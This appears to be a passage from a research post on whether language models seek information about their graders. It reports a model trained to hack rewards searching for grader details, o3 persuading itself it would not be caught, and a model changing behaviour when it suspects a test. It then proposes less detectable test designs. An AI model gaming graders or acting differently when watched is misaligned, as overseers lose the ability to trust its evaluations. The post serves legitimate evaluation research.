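Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to hack its rewards, and this version seems to search out of habit. Højmark and colleagues asked it simple questions in a chat about which coding style somebody preferred. In 23 of 96 samples it gave no usable answer, because it tried to look the answer up in a code repository, on the web or in hidden instructions, none of which it could reach. They interpret this as the model searching for information about graders, as its training had encouraged,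 even though there was none to find. In those samples it failed to answer a question that it otherwise almost always got right.

The evidence can't distinguish the fourth agent from the others, because none of these experiments required a model to give something up for information about its grader after it had made its last useful choice. The evidence also doesn't show why o3 wants a high score, if it does. One commenter on the toy environment argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would not take such obvious bait, because that would reveal its misalignment. One of the researchers replied that nobody can currently tell. At that stage, o3 had not had training that penalised it for seeming misaligned, and it often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers really wanted it to follow the hint.

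### When the model recognises the test

All of these predictions assume that the agent takes the boxes at face value. A model that suspects its character is being tested may choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see. In the example with the vague request, an agent that wants the score should not read even a free sheet if it thinks doing so has more than a 44% chance of bringing a score of zero. It would then look to the experimenter like an agent with no interest in its grader.

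Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they stated the preferences of the grader and another party in the prompt. They measured how much more often a model used a coding style when the grader was the one who preferred it. When the preferences were in the user's message, the difference for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. Adding one line that made the task look like a test changed these figures to −9 and −5. In one transcript, the model raised the possibility that the conflict was a trap. The same method also failed to show a consistent difference between o3's early and late checkpoints, so the researchers instead changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning.

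A test that offers to reveal the grading script in return for two points is especially easy for a model to recognise, because few real tasks include such an offer. A less conspicuous test would use a limit that coding agents already face, such as a fixed number of commands. Each command used on the grading script would leave one fewer for the task, and the experimenter could measure how quickly the model stops searching as the limit tightens.

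The workspace should also contain files that are as easy to find as the grading script but don't affect the score. If the model stops opening those files as commands become scarce but keeps opening the grading script, ordinary curiosity about its surroundings is a less likely explanation. Discarding transcripts in which the model mentions a test would remove only some of the cases where it suspects one, because it can suspect a test without writing that down.
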